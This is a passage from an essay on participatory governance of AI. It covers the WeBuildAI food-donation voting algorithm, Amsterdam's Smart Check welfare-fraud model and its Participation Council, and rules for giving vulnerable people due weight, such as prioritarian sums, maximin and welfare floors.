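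In community-based system dynamics, people who know a problem at first hand draw a diagram of its causes, including feedback loops, before engineers decide what a system should predict. Patients discussing the health algorithm that predicted costs, for instance, might have drawn a loop in which people who distrust doctors make fewer visits and therefore cost less, so the algorithm gives them a low score and they get less help. Engineers still choose the target, but seeing that diagram would have given them a reason to doubt cost as a target before training anything.

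### Models that vote on people's behalf

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, sends donated food to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff tended to choose organisations they had used recently, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations built to share the food more evenly.

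Each participant compared about 100 pairs of organisations that could receive a food donation, using facts such as their distance from the donor and when they had last received food. A program learned from these answers to predict how that person would rank any set of organisations. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and 5 of the 15 who compared the two methods preferred their own rule. One of the five preferred his rule even though it matched only 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%, because he trusted his considered principles more than his case-by-case choices.

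When a donation arrives, 23 such models rank the organisations, and the algorithm combines the rankings by Borda count. In a ranking of m organisations, the first receives m − 1 points, the next m − 2, and the last none. Participants also discussed how much each group's vote should count. On average they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.

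Suppose there are three organisations, A, B and C, and 100 votes divided in this way. The staff rank them A, B, C. The recipient organisations and volunteers rank them B, C, A, and the donors rank them C, B, A. The scores are:

- A: 46 × 2 = 92
- B: 46 × 1 + 43 × 2 + 11 × 1 = 143
- C: 43 × 1 + 11 × 2 = 65

B wins because nobody ranks it last. If only first choices counted, A would win by 46 votes to 43, although everyone except the staff ranks A last.

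Virtual democracy means predicting people's votes instead of consulting them each time. The predictions can be wrong, and in the food project about one predicted comparison in ten was. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* that Borda count is robust to such errors. If one option's true average score is far enough ahead of another's, the chance that errors will reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also constructed a case in which a large family of rules based on head-to-head majorities would probably reverse a clear result.

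Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received least would have got about 20% of the donations, compared with about 5% when staff allocated them. The Gini index, which is 0 if everyone receives the same and 100 if one organisation receives everything, would have fallen from 68 to 42. The typical journey would have been slightly shorter. This was a simulation, so it cannot show whether the organisations could have used the extra food. In practice the algorithm recommends 12 organisations, and a human dispatcher makes the choice.

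The project also corrected the staff's belief that volunteers cared most about short drives. The volunteers' models varied widely, and one employee began to wonder whether she had heard only from those who complained. This supports premise 5 only modestly, because it concerns what volunteers want rather than a harm. The people who eat the food had no models of their own. A virtual voter can rank food pantries but, unlike a real voter, cannot object to the algorithm or notice that something has changed.

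### The power to end a project

Bondi and colleagues want community representatives to have the power to end both the project and the partnership, and want everyone to agree to this at the start. Researchers who know their partners can leave have a strong reason to take complaints seriously. Bondi and colleagues also recommend deploying a system in small steps and widening its use only when it meets agreed criteria, which gives the community several chances to stop it.

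| Mechanism | Who takes part | What they are asked | What happens to the answers | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse Voices panel | People from an overlooked group, or who work closely with it | What a draft policy gets wrong or leaves out | Organisers send them to the draft's authors | The authors |
| Pol.is in vTaiwan | Anyone who joins online | Whether they agree with other people's statements | Officials receive the points of wide agreement | The government |
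| Community-based system dynamics | People who know the problem at first hand | What causes what | Engineers use the diagram to define the task | The engineers |
| WeBuildAI | Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations | Which organisation should get a donation | Models of their preferences vote on each donation | The dispatcher |
| Power to end a project | Community partners | Whether to continue | The project stops if they refuse | Nobody in the partnership |

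On Arnstein's ladder, Diverse Voices and vTaiwan are forms of consultation. WeBuildAI is closer to partnership, because participants' votes went directly into the algorithm and participants helped set the weights. If affected people can end a project, they have delegated power over that one decision.

The power to end a project can still be weaker than it looks. If a public agency owns the software, it can continue the project after its academic partners withdraw. A small charity that depends on the project's money may not dare to end it. A veto can also do harm, for example if the leaders of a patients' group stopped a screening tool that most patients wanted. But without a veto, people who think a project should not exist can stop it only if its owners agree.

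### Smart Check: a welfare algorithm and its critics

The best-documented test of participation in a public AI project took place in Amsterdam, where the city consulted welfare recipients about an algorithm that would assess people like them. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

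Amsterdam began designing the system, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers were already screening every application for welfare and sending suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records and make unannounced visits to people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted an algorithm to do the first screening so that it could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. The city predicted that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

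City officials knew the risks. The Dutch cabinet had been forced to resign in 2021 over a childcare benefits scandal, in which the government had used an algorithm and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. The Amsterdam team chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, and excluded sex, nationality and age. The team trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

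In autumn 2021, city employees presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent welfare clients. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. After two more meetings, the city had adopted some of the council's suggestions, reducing the number of variables and removing some that could introduce bias, including age. But the council objected to the project itself. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It also argued that using an algorithm on all applications was disproportionate because only about 3% were fraudulent.

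The city continued. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, later said there was "too much emotion" in the group for it to ever support the idea. The council took no further part. *Power to the People?* (2022) observes that abstaining can be a form of participation, and in this case it meant the city could not claim that the council had approved.

### The tests and the reweighting

In May 2022 the team tested the first model on recent applications. Investigators re-examined the people it flagged, who faced no consequences as a result. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results. The city calculated some of them for the reporters because privacy law did not allow it to release individual records.

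The city had to choose a measure of fairness, and the choice made a difference.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who had done nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those the model flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against foreigners by the first two measures and against Dutch people by the last. The city chose to equalise the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The choice is reasonable, but it depends on which burden matters most, and welfare recipients can judge that at least as well as data scientists.

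By the city's measure, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The team corrected this by reweighting the training data. They gave more weight to applications from people with Western nationalities that had deserved investigation and to applications from people with non-Western nationalities that had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and errors in applications, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared.

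Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally (not Frank de Zwart, the scholar of unintended consequences), wrote to officials that this would not guarantee fairness to people in several groups at once, such as migrant women. The city still went ahead with a pilot on real applicants. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch public list of government algorithms, said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than a staff member at choosing whom to investigate. City councillors learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

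### What happened in the pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, was no better at finding applications that needed investigation, and was again biased, but against different people.

| Group comparison | First model | After reweighting | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and non-Dutch | Non-Dutch about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged | Almost equal | Dutch more likely |
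| Men and women | Men 14% more likely | Men still more likely | Women 22% more likely |
| Parents and others | Full-time parents more likely | Larger gap | Applicants with children more likely |

Lighthouse Reports can explain the extra flags. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people, so the model's estimates of wrongdoing were far too high. The city could have dealt with that by raising the score at which the model flagged someone. Nobody has fully explained why the bias changed direction.

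The team wanted another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the city council that it would have been very difficult to justify continuing with an algorithm that "contained enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

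### What the council foresaw and what the tests found

The Participation Council asked the city to stop two months before the first test, but the city did not stop until 20 months after the request. Van der Vliet told the reporters that the possibility of discrimination was "precisely one of the reasons" for the council's opposition. She said this after the failure, so hindsight may have influenced her, but the council had earlier advised removing variables that might cause bias, which supports her account. The council did not predict which groups the model would treat unfairly, and could hardly have done so, because the bias later reversed.

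The tests supplied those details and also showed that the city's own caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the reporters asked van der Vliet about discrimination in the existing system, she replied that the council had always said it was there. Again, people on welfare seem to have known that something was wrong, and the tests showed who was affected.

Neither the council's advice nor the city's tests led anyone to correct the bias against parents. A city spokesperson confirmed that the city's bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports found the problem by examining the model from outside, and found that the reweighting had made it worse. A parent on welfare might have suggested checking for this bias if the city had asked which groups to test, but it is unclear from the existing reports whether the city asked.

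Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' bias while developing the model, and could have corrected it without scoring live applicants in the pilot. This weakens the case against giving the council a veto, which is that the city would have kept a manual process that was also biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, made a similar complaint about the decision to end the pilot, which sent the city back to that process.

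The veto would also have rested on a principle that the tests could not settle, because even an accurate and unbiased Smart Check would have assessed every applicant to catch a few. If 3% of the pilot's applications were fraudulent, about 48 people were cheating and more than 1,500 were not. Whether catching that much fraud justifies assessing everyone is a political choice. On Arnstein's ladder, the council had reached placation, since it could change the model's variables but had no power over whether the model would exist.

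### Participation as cover

Critics of participation worry that officials will use such committees to make a decision look democratic when they have already taken it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They observe that when cities require workshops before approving a building project, experts may hold them and ignore what people say. They distinguish such short consultations from "participation as justice", in which designers and communities work together for a long time and both benefit.

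Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, try to explain why officials often collect objections but then deploy the system largely unchanged. Agencies have to prove they consulted people, so they count meetings and sort comments into categories. A request for a clearer form fits a category, but a demand to abandon the project usually does not, so the demand disappears from the record or has no effect. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap" and think it can happen even when every official acts in good faith.

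Pandey and Saxena draw on 22 public documents about three American cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses an algorithm to screen reports of child abuse and neglect, officials made important decisions during procurement and design, before any community engagement began. In Detroit, a formal process recorded residents' objections to police surveillance but changed nothing. Tawana Petty, who had organised against facial recognition there for years, described herself as "beyond exhausted". Oakland was a partial exception because its surveillance ordinance requires the city council's approval before the police acquire new surveillance technology, although critics saw that officials could avoid this requirement by using a clause about urgent circumstances. Pandey and Saxena chose the three cases for their differences, so the cases cannot show how common the trap is.

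Smart Check fits their theory in one respect, because Amsterdam accepted the objections it could turn into changes to the model and rejected the demand to stop. But the demand stayed on the record. The council put it in a letter, which the city read and overruled. The council needed the authority to make the city stop, or at least to make elected politicians vote on the matter, and a better record would not have helped it.

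The city acted at least partly in good faith. It changed its model in response to the council, disclosed its code when reporters asked and stopped when the results were bad. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes officials who had worked hard to design a fair system and were confident they had succeeded. Their confidence may have been part of the problem. De Koning said that the results after reweighting showed the project could continue "because it was fair", but that answered only one of the council's objections.

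A possible remedy is to record what each contribution changed. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger" to do this. It examines four urban AI projects for evidence of how they recruited and paid people, what roles those people had, what they consented to, and which contributions led to which changes. A general statement that residents influenced the design does not count as evidence. Pandey and Saxena would reply that more detailed records can help filter out dissent more efficiently. A ledger could address that objection if it recorded demands to stop a project and officials had to publish their reasons for refusing them.

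### Who gets paid

Taking part in an evaluation is work. Arnstein quoted a woman, tired of surveys, who complained that the interviewer got $3 an hour "and my washing doesn't get done that day". Some residents had begun to demand a fee. Sloane and colleagues extend the complaint to people who improve AI systems without agreeing to, such as web users who identify objects in pictures to prove they are human. They recommend asking for consent, letting people opt out, and offering to pay those who take part.

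WeBuildAI paid its participants $10 an hour. Bondi and colleagues want communities to receive money or other compensation, and people who significantly influence a design to be credited as co-authors or acknowledged in publications. The cost need not be large. A city that paid 15 people €50 an hour for three two-hour meetings would spend €4,500, about an eighth of what Amsterdam paid Deloitte.

Paying panel members could make them reluctant to criticise a project that provides their income. A city can reduce this risk by paying them for their time, whatever they conclude, and by promising the full amount even if they recommend stopping the project after their first meeting. An independent body could also handle the money. Unpaid panels have a worse bias, because people who cannot afford to miss work will stay away.

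### Who is missing from the room

Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, and the 15 people on the Participation Council could not represent all of them. De Koning could therefore suspect that the council's members were unusually hostile to the project. Voters in WeBuildAI did not represent everyone affected either, since three employees shared 46% of the vote and the people who depended on the donated food had none.

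How closely a panel needs to resemble claimants in general depends on its purpose. To discover a harm, it needs only one member who would recognise it. Suppose a fault affects 5% of claimants, all of whom would recognise it if someone described the plan. A random panel of 15 has a 54% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵) of including at least one of them, and a panel of 45 has a 90% chance. Organisers can improve these odds by recruiting from high-risk groups, although this makes the panel less typical of claimants.

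A panel can consent on behalf of others only if it represents them or they chose it. An organiser who invites 15 people because they are likely to spot problems cannot treat their approval as the approval of 35,000 people. The panel's warnings are still useful, because a developer can check whether they are true.

One compromise is to combine a large survey with small meetings. *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* (Fontes and Jansen, 2025) describes a project in Amsterdam that collected 331 survey responses about data and AI, then held workshops with 30 people, mainly elderly residents and representatives of youth organisations. Nearly all survey respondents accepted air-quality sensors in public places, and most rejected facial recognition in residential areas. In the workshops, people had time to work out conditions, such as being able to withdraw consent later, and they ruled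 out predictive systems for law enforcement. The survey alone would have been a weaker guide to those conditions, especially as a third of participants did not know about the EU's main data protection law.

### Models with millions of users

These methods suit a city or a charity, where an organiser can find the people affected. But a nurse in Manila and a landlord in Leeds may use the same general-purpose model, and no panel could anticipate how it will affect everyone they deal with. Sloane and colleagues saw a conflict between participation, which depends on context, and an industry that makes money by selling the same product everywhere. Each new setting needs more consultation, which costs money, so companies tend to do some at the start and little later.

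*Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) suggests adding a layer, which it calls a "subfloor", between the general model and its applications. People in a field such as health care or journalism would agree on shared data, rules and safeguards, and developers would build their products on them. Nurses and patients could then influence many medical products at once without considering everything the underlying model might do. The proposal works only if developers have to use the subfloor or find it worth using, and it would not help people object to the general model itself.

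Companies can also ask the public about a model's general behaviour. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Pol.is to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. The company later included one principle from the exercise, about disability rights, in the rules for its Claude 3 models. However, Anthropic chose which principle to adopt, and people outside the United States had no vote.

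*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes an approach in which many contributors build a system together but keep their parts separate. For example, a hospital could contribute a model and allow its use for diagnosis but not for insurance. It could later withdraw the model, and a formula could set its share of the proceeds according to how much the model had improved the results. This gives contributors bargaining power, but they can't stop the project by leaving, because the others can rebuild the system without them. People harmed by the system who haven't contributed to it have no such bargaining power.

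### Has participation changed decisions?

Recent studies show that people often take part without having much influence. Pandey and Saxena cite a 2023 survey of more than 80 papers, which found that most projects only consulted people. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) reports that involving frontline users in fields such as logistics, agriculture and clinical care can reveal risks that developers miss, but that most efforts are still limited in scope. Fontes and Jansen describe evaluations of Amsterdam's policymaking, which found that participation often came late and was used more to consult people or legitimise a policy than to let people shape it.

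*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) maps 131 participatory AI projects. Affected people most often helped to define the problem, evaluate the system or govern it, and seldom helped to develop or train the model. This may be reasonable, since a claimant may have more to say about what a welfare system should do than about its code. But Mushkani included only projects that documented a way for people to influence decisions, and searched mainly in English and German. The map therefore cannot show how often developers ignore people, or what happens where nobody publishes a record.

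Participation has had some clear successes. *The urban right to AI* (2026) lists eight participatory projects and their outcomes. In one, patients, clinicians and ethicists helped to design medical AI and identified risks of bias, though the project was short of resources. In another, WeBuildAI, participants determined how the algorithm ranked charities. In both cases the organisers had wanted help with a question they could not answer alone. Projects that stopped because affected people asked them to are much harder to find. Smart Check did stop, but because of its test results and the political embarrassment they would have caused.

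*The urban right to AI* concludes that participation in cities should begin when officials commission and buy a system, not only after they deploy it. Amsterdam first consulted the Participation Council about two years after it began to design Smart Check. By then the choice of variables was still open to discussion, but the city had already decided that the problem was fraud. Van der Vliet and other advocates thought welfare recipients had more pressing problems, including the rising cost of living and the need to document every change in their circumstances. Hans de Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied for it.

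## What it means to give the most vulnerable due weight

Bondi and colleagues use the example of a town voting on whether to build a heavily polluting factory near a river to explain why a simple vote is a risky way to decide. Most residents want the factory, but it would badly damage the lives of the people beside the site. Those neighbours' concerns, they write, "must be given due weight".

This is the moral half of premise 5, and "due weight" could mean at least four things.

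| Meaning | What the town owes the neighbours |
|---|---|
| Being heard | It must ask for their objections and answer them, but may still build |
| Counting for more | It must treat a loss to them as worse than an equal loss to others, though large enough benefits can outweigh it |
| Coming first | It must do what is best for them, and consider other people only to break ties |
| Holding a veto | It may build only if they agree |

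Officials can put the neighbours first without asking them anything, whereas a veto lets the neighbours decide for themselves. They might accept the factory in return for new houses.

Bondi and colleagues' text supports several of these meanings. They ask for "due consideration" of the most vulnerable people's perspective, which might require only a hearing. But they also say nobody's capabilities are a mere means to other people's welfare, and that a project must not take away basic entitlements to raise the total. A town that only listened before building the factory would not meet that standard. They also propose a veto, in that community representatives should be able to end a project.

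### Who counts as most vulnerable

The most vulnerable people are defined by how exposed they are to harm, how severe that harm would be, and whether they lack a way to escape it or seek redress. These criteria can each identify different people as the most vulnerable.

| Resident | Exposure to the smoke | Likely harm | Exit or redress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner beside the site | Highest | A cough and a cheaper house | Can sell, or hire a lawyer |
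| Child with asthma, a mile away | Low | Dangerous attacks | Depends on parents |
| Migrant tenant, two streets away | High | Chronic bronchitis | Cannot afford to move and fears officials |

An evaluator who measured only pollution would put the homeowner first, and one who asked a doctor would put the child first. Neither would put the tenant first, though the tenant would probably suffer longest. No formula settles the order, but severe harm that a person cannot escape should generally count most, because money can make up for a fall in a home's value more easily than for damaged lungs.

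Lists of vulnerable groups are a cruder guide. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) mentions gender, age and disability as grounds on which groups are vulnerable. Such a list can remind an evaluator to look for the child, but it leaves out the tenant's fear of officials.

Vulnerability to a project is also different from being badly off in general. Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?*, distinguishes people who are worse off over their whole lives, those who are worse off now, and those with the most urgent needs. Suppose a health service can either slightly relieve a painful illness among the rich or pay for seaside holidays for the poor, who would benefit more than the patients would. Someone who gives priority to urgent needs may choose to treat the rich patients, though their lives are better overall. An evaluator has to decide which of these comparisons matters before choosing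 a rule for weighing people's interests.

### Five rules and one factory

Suppose the town has 1,000 residents, and an evaluator scores each person's welfare from 0 to 100. (Under PACT the scores would represent capabilities.) The 900 people who live away from the river score 80, and the factory would raise each of them to 82. The 100 neighbours score 20 and would fall to 10. If people vote for their own interests, the factory wins by 900 to 100.

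The evaluator could instead compare the two outcomes with one of these rules, where w₁ to wₙ are the residents' scores.

| Rule | Formula | Without the factory | With the factory | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | w₁ + … + wₙ | 74,000 | 74,800 | Build |
| Weighted sum, with k = 2 | k × (neighbours' total) + (everyone else's total) | 76,000 | 75,800 | Do not build |
| Prioritarian sum | √w₁ + … + √wₙ | 8,497 | 8,466 | Do not build |
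| Maximin | lowest of w₁ to wₙ | 20 | 10 | Do not build |
| Floor at 15 | every w at least 15 | Met | Broken | Do not build |

The majority gain 1,800 points and the neighbours lose 1,000, so the plain sum rises by 800. If each of the neighbours' points counts k times, their loss becomes 1,000k. The weighted sum therefore falls, and the verdict changes, once k exceeds 1.8.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a weighted rule for judging algorithms, but it adds each group's average welfare, whereas the rule above adds totals. With k = 1, a group of 100 therefore counts as much as a group of 900, and the factory would fail because the neighbours' average falls by 10 while the majority's rises by only 2. Anyone who borrows such a formula should check whether it adds averages or totals.

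Giving extra weight to one group also means that a person just outside it counts for much less than a person just inside it. A prioritarian sum avoids this by applying the same function to everyone's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the general form as g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ), where g always rises but gets flatter as welfare increases. If g is the square root, raising someone's welfare from 10 to 20 adds 1.31 to the total, while raising it from 80 to 90 adds 0.54. Prioritarians hold that the same gain in welfare matters more if the person is worse off. This is different from the familiar point that an extra pound helps a poor person more, because welfare already measures how much the pound helps.

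They have not agreed on a function. If the evaluator raised each score to the power 0.7 instead of 0.5, the total would rise by about 24 and the factory would pass. Parfit admits that his view does not specify how much priority the worse off should have, and that people must use their judgement. Someone has to choose the square root, just as someone has to choose k = 2, although the square root looks more scientific.

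Another option is to set weights by rank, so that the worst-off person's score counts most, the next person's counts a little less, and so on. Strangely, whether a change counts as an improvement can then depend on someone it does not affect, as the encyclopedia's entry illustrates. Able rises from 50 to 54, Baker falls from 100 to 90, and Rick's score stays the same. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the change is an improvement if Rick is at 70 (the weighted total rises from 390 to 392) but not if he is at 10 (it falls from 230 to 228).

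Maximin comes from Rawls's difference principle, though Rawls applied it to primary goods, not welfare. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) describes maximin as giving the worst-off group infinite weight. Because maximin uses only the lowest score, it cannot distinguish two plans that leave the worst-off person at the same level, even if one is better for everyone else. Such ties can be common. When *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) judged the entries in a 2021 test of search systems by their worst results, 83% were tied. The usual fix, leximin, breaks a tie by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third, and so on.

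A floor is easy to explain, but its level is hard to choose. If the evaluator set it at 8 instead of 15, the factory would pass. At 25, the neighbours would already be below it, and the town would need a further rule that nobody below the floor may lose anything.

### Badly hurt but well off

In the example above, the people who lose are also the poorest. Suppose instead that the 100 neighbours own villas and are at 80, while the other 900 residents are at 20. The factory again takes 10 points from each neighbour and gives 2 to everyone else. The vote is still 900 to 100, and the plain sum still rises by 800. But the square-root total now rises by about 139. The factory is also better under maximin, because the lowest score rises from 20 to 22, and nobody falls below a floor of 15.

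Rules that favour the worst off do not protect everyone whom a project hurts badly. That may be right, since a town can reasonably ask wealthy people to give up something for poor ones. But if smoke from a project would poison wealthy villa owners, most people would think the owners had a valid complaint despite their wealth. Protecting them requires a right against serious injury that holds whatever a person's overall welfare. Such a right fits Bondi and colleagues' language of basic entitlements better than any overall score does.

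### The worst group's error

Machine learning has its own version of maximin. Engineers usually train a model to make as few errors as possible on average, but they can instead choose the model that minimises

max(error₁, error₂, …),

where each number is the error rate for one group. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes algorithms of this kind that Diana and colleagues published in 2021. Their aim was to reduce the largest loss of any group, without requiring the groups' losses to be equal.

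Suppose a team can choose among three models, and 10% of the people they assess belong to a minority.

| Model | Majority's error rate | Minority's error rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 20% | 5.6% |
| B | 7% | 12% | 7.5% |
| C | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Model A has the lowest average error, and Model B has the lowest error for the worst-served group. A team that insisted on equal error rates would have to choose Model C, which is worse than Model B for every group.

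Choosing B gives the minority priority, but only in reducing errors, and the formula counts all errors equally, however much damage each one does. It also protects only the groups that the team has defined. A group with a low error rate can still contain a few people whom the system fails every time. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that maximin concerns the worst-off individual, and suggests looking at the worst-off 5% of people as an approximation.

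The formula also compares the models only with each other. If all three models hurt the minority, the team will learn which hurts them least, but not whether the minority would be better off with no model. To find that out, the team has to include not building a model as one of the options.

### Levelling down

Model C illustrates an old objection to equality, which Parfit called the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must be good in one way, even if the only method is to make the better-off worse off. On that view, it would be in one way better to blind everyone who can see, though this would not help any blind person.

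Giving priority to the worse off avoids the levelling-down objection. Parfit compares badly off people to people at high altitude, who struggle to breathe because the air is thin and would struggle just as much if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, the claim of an AI project's poor neighbours depends on how badly off they are, and would be no weaker if the other residents were equally poor. A prioritarian therefore sees nothing good in a change that harms the majority and leaves the neighbours as they were.

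Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection without seriously revising their view. Some egalitarians reply that they would never recommend levelling down, because they care about welfare as well as equality. Parfit (2012) answers that this is not enough, since a theory can reach the right overall verdict and still give an implausible reason along the way.

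The objection applies slightly to Bondi and colleagues because they want AI to equalise capabilities as well as expand them. An evaluator who scored the two aims separately would have to give a project that disabled the majority some credit for making capabilities more equal. Bondi and colleagues could reject that credit without changing much of their view, because their examples all concern people who lack something and need more of it.

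### Small losses and large crowds

Critics also worry that a small group could block large benefits to everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on prioritarianism gives a clear case against leximin. Darsh and a group of others have a serious chronic illness, and Darsh is slightly worse off because he also gets headaches. One pill could either stop his headaches from getting a little worse or cure everyone else of the illness. Leximin gives the pill to Darsh, even if the others number in the thousands.

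This is a good reason to reject absolute priority, but a prioritarian sum does not have this result. Under the square-root rule, the neighbours' loss is worth 131 points and each gain to another resident about 0.11, so the factory would pass if 1,179 people gained from it instead of 900.

Large numbers also cause the opposite problem. If the factory served a city of 100,000, the square-root total would rise by about 11,000, and the neighbours' loss would hardly affect it. Many AI products have millions of users, so a slight convenience for each user could outweigh the ruin of a hundred people under almost any finite weight. A floor prevents this. But if every loss below the floor were decisive, Darsh's headache would be a problem again, so the floor should exclude only serious losses, such as losing a home or the ability to breathe easily.

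A veto can also block benefits, but people who hold one can bargain. Suppose each of the 900 gave up 1.2 of their 2 points and the neighbours received all of it. Each neighbour would gain 10.8 points and end at 20.8, everyone else would end at 80.8, and the factory would pass under every rule in the table. Real compensation is rarely so efficient, and no payment restores a damaged lung. The neighbours should not each hold a separate veto, because the last to agree could demand nearly all the gains. A vote among the neighbours would reduce that risk.

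Giving priority to the vulnerable does not always disadvantage other people. Bondi and colleagues cite Project Drawdown, which ranked educating girls sixth among 100 practical ways to stop climate change.

### Can anyone compare these people's welfare?

This arithmetic assumes that a point of welfare means the same for a neighbour as for anyone else. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, since each is in a different mind. If he was right, nobody can say whether 900 small gains outweigh 100 large losses.

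The rules do not all need the same information, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out what each requires.

| Rule | What an evaluator must be able to compare |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | The size of different people's gains and losses |
| Maximin | Who is worse off than whom |
| Prioritarian sum (using powers such as the square root) | Levels, gains and losses, on a scale with a true zero |
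| Counting people below a line | Whether each person is above or below it |

The result of a prioritarian sum can depend on which level of welfare counts as zero. If the evaluator added 100 to every score, the plain sum would still rise by 800 and maximin would still exclude the factory, but the square-root total would rise by about 20 instead of falling by 31. An evaluator who cannot say what zero welfare means should therefore not rely on a prioritarian sum to decide a close case.

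Another argument for a floor is that it needs the least information. An evaluator can establish that a family has no home without measuring how unhappy it is. The encyclopedia adds that comparing people's functionings or resources may be less morally problematic than comparing how well their desires are satisfied, partly because some people's tastes are much more expensive than others'. PACT has this advantage over a survey of happiness.

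Vei and colleagues propose ranking AI harms by severity without assigning exact values because, they note, curators of the AI Incident Database often give the same incident different severity scores. A ranking can establish that losing a home is worse than losing an afternoon, but not how many lost afternoons would be as bad as one lost home. It can therefore support a rule that no one should suffer harm beyond a certain severity, but it can't be used to add up harms across people.

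### Disagreement among the neighbours

The neighbours may disagree. Some might want jobs at the factory, and others might have weak lungs. If the town consults "the neighbours" as one body, the job-seekers could outvote the sick, and the original problem would happen again on a smaller scale.

Bondi and colleagues expect trade-offs within groups as well as between them, so they are right to insist on individual capabilities. Suppose the neighbours' average loss of 10 comes from 50 who lose nothing and 50 who fall from 20 to 0. The plain sum is the same, but the square-root total falls by 124 instead of 31. An evaluator should therefore weigh individuals where possible, and treat a group's average or majority opinion as a rough guide.

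The neighbours also need somebody to speak for them. Bondi and colleagues recommend a panel with at least one member from every affected group, and often look for partners at non-profits and community organisations. One person cannot express all the views of a divided group, and the head of a charity may never have lived near a factory. Such people can still give useful warnings, but they can accept the factory on the neighbours' behalf only if the neighbours have authorised them to. Bondi and colleagues also want consultation to be open to every community member throughout a project, which lets people contradict their supposed representatives.

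### Consensus or priority?

Bondi and colleagues recommend deliberating to find an "overlapping consensus", a set of decisions that everyone can reasonably accept. They take the term from Rawls, who used it for agreement among people who accept the same principles for different reasons. A Christian and an atheist might both support religious freedom, for example.

In the factory case, consensus and priority for the worst off lead to the same decision, because the neighbours would never agree to the plan. But if the factory already existed and the proposal were to close it, the 900 would lose 2 points each and the 100 would gain 10. The prioritarian sum and maximin both favour closing it, but the majority may refuse, and without a consensus the factory stays open. A search for consensus gives everyone a veto over change, so vulnerable people can block new harms, but others can also block the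 removal of harms that vulnerable people already suffer. Pol.is, which multiplies the groups' levels of agreement, would score both building and closing the factory at zero if each group voted in its own interest.

The word "reasonably" might solve this, since one could say that the majority cannot reasonably insist on 2 points each when their neighbours can hardly breathe. But then the priority of the worst off has already decided the matter, and the discussion only confirms it.

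The two ideas work better in sequence. Basic entitlements would first rule out any option, including leaving things as they are, that seriously injures someone. People would then try to agree on what remains open, such as where to build a cleaner factory and who should pay for its filters. If no option passed, the town would have to choose the one with the least serious injury, and consensus would be unlikely to help.

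Some disputes are about values, and no filter can resolve them. Bondi and colleagues imagine a community that finds it acceptable to hunt elephants and a research team that wants to stop poaching. They accept that such a project may have to end. That is sensible for a research partnership, but a town doesn't have that option with the people who live beside the river.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

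Bondi and colleagues mention Arrow's impossibility theorem as a limit on combining preferences, but rightly add that it need not stop anyone from designing good systems.

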